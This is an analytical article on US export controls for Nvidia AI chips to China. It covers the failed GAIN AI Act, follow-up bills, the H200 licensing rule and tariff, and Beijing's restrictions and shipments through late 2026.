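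The two companies had another reason to like the bill. It would have created a class of "trusted United States persons", who could send chips to their own data centres in most foreign countries without the licences then required. To qualify, a company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, meet security standards and be no more than 10 per cent owned from countries of concern. American cloud companies with data centres around the world would have gained a lot from this exemption, which probably explains much of their support. Anthropic's interest was more direct, because it buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers.

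### What the critics got right

Brookings argued that a right of first refusal lowers prices, because a Chinese buyer who knows that an American can take the chips at the last minute has less reason to spend time negotiating or to offer a good price. It also objected that Nvidia would have to publish details of its deals, which foreign chipmakers could use against the company. That objection applies to the September draft, which required sellers to disclose price and quantity. The November bill did not require them to publish prices, contract terms, delivery schedules or customers' names.

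Its criticism of the word "backlog" is harder to answer. Someone would have to decide what a "commercially standard" delivery time is for a product whose delivery times change from quarter to quarter. A company could make an honest 12-month forecast, have a problem at a supplier's factory, and then face officials who thought it should have foreseen the problem. Brookings disclosed Amazon and Microsoft as donors, but both were on the other side of this argument, so the donations are no reason to discount its case.

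In his commentary for CSIS, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the act protectionism. He thought it would ration older chips that posed no security threat, and that the paperwork could delay deliveries to Americans too. He was wrong to describe those chips as otherwise unrestricted, because the H20 had needed a licence since April 2025. But he was right that the bill had drifted away from national security, since its certification tested whether Americans wanted a chip, not what the Chinese military could do with it. With enough supply, an exporter could have certified a sale of Nvidia's most powerful chip as easily as a sale of H20s, and only the existing rules would have prevented it.

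### The defeat

The bill divided Trump's supporters. Banks promoted it on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "American first" measure, and his office circulated a National Review article, *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025). The White House sided with industry. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill, and in November White House officials urged Congress to leave it out of the defence bill.

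On 3 December 2025, Huang met Trump and then met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters at the Capitol that the GAIN AI Act was "even more detrimental" to the United States than the AI Diffusion Rule.

Huang's comparison is hard to believe for the November bill. The Diffusion Rule covered most of the world, while the bill added a condition to sales in about two dozen countries and loosened the rules for trusted American companies elsewhere. The comparison fit the September draft better, because that draft had much wider licensing requirements. It is also more plausible for China alone, because the Diffusion Rule barely changed direct sales there, while the bill could have stopped them whenever an American order was late.

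Negotiators released the final defence bill on 7 December without the GAIN AI Act. Reports that they would leave it out had already appeared on the day of Huang's meetings, so the meetings probably did not decide the matter.

It is hard to judge how much Nvidia's earlier lobbying mattered. The company had access to the people making the decision, and it got the result it wanted. But Trump would have had to sign the bill, his party controlled both chambers, and his officials opposed the provision. That could have been enough to defeat the provision without Nvidia's lobbying.

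Nvidia may also have helped shape the White House's view. Sacks warned that developing countries might end up running Chinese models on Huawei's systems, which is also the last step of Huang's argument for selling to China. Sacks could have got this idea from Huang or worked it out himself. American lobbying disclosures don't settle the question, because they list the bills a company lobbied on and what it spent, but not what its representatives said to whom.

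### The bills that followed

On 4 December 2025, as GAIN was failing, the Republican Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act. It would have required BIS, for 30 months, to refuse licences for chips more powerful than those China could already buy. The September draft of GAIN had recommended a policy close to this, but the SAFE Chips Act would have made it binding, without reference to American demand. Four days later Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, which the SAFE Chips Act would have blocked. The bill has not become law.

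Banks and Warren tried again on 30 April 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Ricketts was among the original cosponsors, according to FDD Action (2026). Banks's office announced in July that the act was in the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity.

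That certification is GAIN's main idea in a different form, with the government certifying instead of the exporter. The announcement does not mention a right of first refusal. Banks also presented the act as support for Trump's policy, and his office said the administration had already put GAIN's "core principles" into its January 2026 rule on H200 exports. That framing would make it more awkward for the White House, which had opposed GAIN as an obstacle to exports, to oppose the act.

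The Chinese government objected to the AI OVERWATCH Act and two companion measures, Chow (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One of the companion measures, the Chip Security Act, would require ways of checking whether chips had been diverted. Nvidia also objected. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions.

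Huang's resignation that November made the politics harder for Nvidia. Trump had taken him to China in May, and now the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, supported an investigation into Huang's possible influence on chip policy (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, the day Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed to attach all three measures to the final defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). H200 sales could continue case by case.

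Huang's testimony that day that America should get the best chips first does not strictly contradict his opposition to GAIN. He was talking about the most advanced chips, while GAIN also covered the H20. Under the bill, a late order for a new chip might have blocked the export of an old one. A company can also follow a principle voluntarily without wanting officials to check its order book.

But if Nvidia always served Americans first, as it said, a narrower law covering only its newest chips should have changed little for the company. Huang's principle leaves Nvidia to decide when American demand has been met. GAIN would have given American customers a way to challenge that decision, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would have the Commerce Department judge supply.

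When the Select Committee on the CCP released Huang's interview, Moolenaar and Mast set a year-end deadline for an export control law, which left Congress little time. Bills that have not passed, including both of the separate GAIN bills, will expire when the new Congress takes office in January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

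## Licences, shipments and sales: the H200 approval and China's response

On 8 December 2025, the day after negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. The Commerce Department would vet the buyers. The approval did not cover Blackwell or its successor, Rubin (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*). Trump wrote that he had told Xi Jinping, who "responded positively!" In exchange for the approval, the US government would take 25 per cent, compared with 15 per cent under the earlier arrangement for the H20. A legal analysis on JD Supra calls the 25 per cent a "fee".

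### The reasoning and the objections

Trump reportedly concluded that H200 sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) attributes this account to one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. Officials had considered options ranging from allowing no exports to allowing all of them, with the aim of flooding the Chinese market and overwhelming Huawei.

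Even if Huawei's systems were as good, the reasoning would leave out quantity. China can make only a limited number of chips, and every H200 it imports adds to its supply.

Nvidia applauded the decision and said that vetting commercial customers would "strike a thoughtful balance" between economic and security priorities. Huang had told reporters on 3 December, while visiting Washington, that he did not know whether China would accept the H200.

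Critics of the sale feared that China would use the chips to build AI with military uses. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, responded for the administration in a bureau press release. He said export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology. That last claim is close to Huang's argument. Whether Kessler's statement answers the security objection depends on how good the conditions are.

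Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip" in talks with China. He pointed out that the department had added no Chinese company to its export blacklist since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. According to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, the department had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks because the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. This supports Meeks's point about the blacklist but does not show that the H200 approval was a concession.

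### The conditions in the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into force on 15 January 2026. Under the revision, officials review applications for certain chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States.

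The H200 is well under the rule's TPP limit. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, is only just under it. Its TPP is about 20,900, based on its published speed, so BIS probably set the limit to allow it. Nvidia's B30A is well over the limit.

The exporter must also certify that the sale meets conditions on:

- **supply**: the exports will not delay any American order for any of the company's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from American users;
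- **volume**: the chips sent to China and Macau will have no more than half the total processing power of the same chips shipped to customers in the United States since launch;
- **users**: no military or intelligence body will use the chips, even over the internet, and the exporter will give BIS a list of planned remote users from China and seven other places;
- **testing**: an independent American laboratory will check samples from every shipment, in the United States, before it leaves.

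The supply condition looks much like the GAIN AI Act's backlog test, but is broader in that it counts delays to any advanced chip the company makes. However, it counts only delays caused by the export, a limit GAIN did not include. The rule also gives American buyers no right of first refusal.

The volume condition is looser than it sounds because it counts all past sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers since launch, it could send 500,000 to China, even if those customers had since switched to Blackwell.

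The conditions on users are the hardest to enforce. Nvidia must get much of the information from its Chinese customers, including a description of how they screen their own users. BIS promises to check the certifications, but a laboratory in the United States can test only what a chip can do, not who will log in to it later. The pace of review is another concern. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

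### Why the chips pass through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States. If a company ships the same chips to China from abroad, officials still presume that they will deny the licence, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States and have them tested before exporting them to China.

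When the chips enter the United States, they incur a tariff that Trump imposed on 14 January 2026 in the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff is 25 per cent of the value of certain advanced chips, with exemptions for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, public bodies and several other uses. It therefore applies to chips that White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes as "not intended for use in the United States". Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they later export, a refund called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out for the chip tariff.

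The legal problems with the 15 per cent arrangement probably explain much of this structure. A tariff is a tax on imports, not on exports or licences, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation justifies the tariff on the grounds that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs and depends too much on foreign supply, but a chip that stops in America for a laboratory test on its way to Shanghai does not add to that dependence. A court might also ask whether a duty that falls mainly on goods about to leave the country is really an export tax.

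The government charges the duty on a chip's value at the border, not on what the Chinese customer pays, and the importer owes it even if no sale follows. Press reports often call it a cut of Nvidia's revenue. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes it as "a 25% cut of every sale", which conveys the purpose of the deal but misstates how the charge works. The main text of the proclamation mentions neither China nor a share of sales.

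### China's restrictions

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including "back doors" that could let outsiders track or disable the chips. Nvidia denied building any. Chinese authorities then urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September the regulator reportedly told large technology firms to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a less powerful product Nvidia had designed for China. Huang said he was "disappointed" and that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to.

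Huang was more confident about the H200. At the CES trade show in Las Vegas on 6 January 2026, he said demand from Chinese customers was very high and Nvidia had started up its supply chain. He expected to learn of Beijing's consent from purchase orders, not an announcement. The following week, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. David Sacks had already said that China was "rejecting" the chip, as *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted when BIS announced its rule.

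Huang may have been right about the customers, but they still needed permission from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which reviewed each purchase separately. In May, Huang said China had "all the chips they need". By that month, the US Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing to them.

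In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy some H200s for training AI models, according to a report by The Information cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

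Beijing's reported reason was a fear of relying on American technology, which is grounds for rationing a chip. The security complaint about the H20 was different, because a back door would justify keeping a chip out of Chinese data centres altogether.

### The chips that arrived

On 14 July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China, but in a "very small quantity" that he called "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then, Washington had approved more buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

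Shipments were soon no longer "trivial". By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 chips, Tom's Hardware reported, citing the Financial Times. The US allowed each company up to 100,000, but 10,000 is enough to train a serious model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run that many chips.

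By early November, several large Chinese internet companies each had about 10,000 H200s, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. Two people said about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve bulk imports. Small numbers had also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

According to its accounts, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or about 2 per cent of its revenue. This was far more than the "insignificant" H20 sales of a year earlier, but only about half of the $4.6 billion in H20s that Nvidia had sold in early 2025 before Washington stopped the trade.

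The $2.4 billion cannot include most of the chips in Hong Kong. Divided among 600,000 chips, it would be $4,000 each, far below any plausible price for an H200. At an assumed $30,000 each, it would equal the price of about 80,000 chips, which fits much better with several companies receiving 10,000 apiece and some further deliveries. Nvidia had probably not sold most of the stockpile, or at least had not yet counted it as revenue.

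A 25 per cent duty on the full $2.4 billion would bring the government $600 million. The actual duty on those sales could be lower, because the value an importer declares at the border may be less than the final price in China. Licensed Hopper products could also include H20s, which may not be subject to the duty. But the government's receipts could be higher if they include duty on chips that Nvidia had not sold, since any of the chips in Hong Kong that had come through the United States would have been subject to duty when they entered the country.

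### The November halt

On 16 November, four days after Huang's resignation, BIS published a 132-page rule on overseas data centres, aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips outside China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule tightened controls on exports to data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also required new licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales under way had 90 days to get the licences.

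Congress had been pressing the bureau on this for months. At the July hearing, the Republican Bill Huizenga attacked guidance from 31 May about a possible loophole that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain Blackwell chips. He said the guidance let the companies keep them. Kessler replied that any company without a licence should report itself, which Huizenga called "unacceptable".

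The next day, 17 November, Colette Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. The company's forecast for the following quarter included none. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Several explanations are possible. Beijing was still blocking bulk imports, so Nvidia had little reason to add to the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Its new managers may also have wanted to reduce their political risk while Congress investigated the company. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, describes the managers as markedly more cautious about China than Huang had been. Nvidia's board had also just set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The new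 BIS rule came a day earlier, but Kress did not connect it to the halt in sales.

Huang returned on 23 November. Nvidia said its directors were satisfied, based on input from the US government, that his return posed no national security risk, while lawmakers from both parties objected, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). As of 5 December, Nvidia had not announced that it would resume the shipments.

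### What the sales can show about dependence

Huang argues that if Washington allows sales, Chinese developers will keep building on American technology. The low H200 sales do not refute him, because they mostly reflect Beijing's instructions rather than what buyers wanted. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the unofficial market in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwells, which Nvidia could not legally sell there, cost more than 20 million yuan.

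Prices like these partly reflect a small supply, but companies were also placing very large orders for what they could get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. These were orders, not deliveries, and Beijing had stopped purchases of a similar product the year before. Even so, the orders are hard to reconcile with Huang's claim that China had all the chips it needed, and they weaken the White House's reported view that Huawei already offered an equivalent.

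Huang's claim that American export controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei fits the record less well. It reasonably described the H200's situation until December 2025. From then on, the US was licensing more chips than China would let in, and the Chinese government was largely responsible for protecting Huawei from competition with the H200.

Nvidia shipped the chips for only a few months and in small numbers, so it is still untested whether they would keep Chinese developers dependent. Beijing's reported plan would make dependence less likely, because Chinese companies would train their models on a limited number of H200s and run them mostly on Chinese processors. They would get the better models that opponents of the sales worry about, while Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would supply the much larger number of chips needed to run those models for the public.
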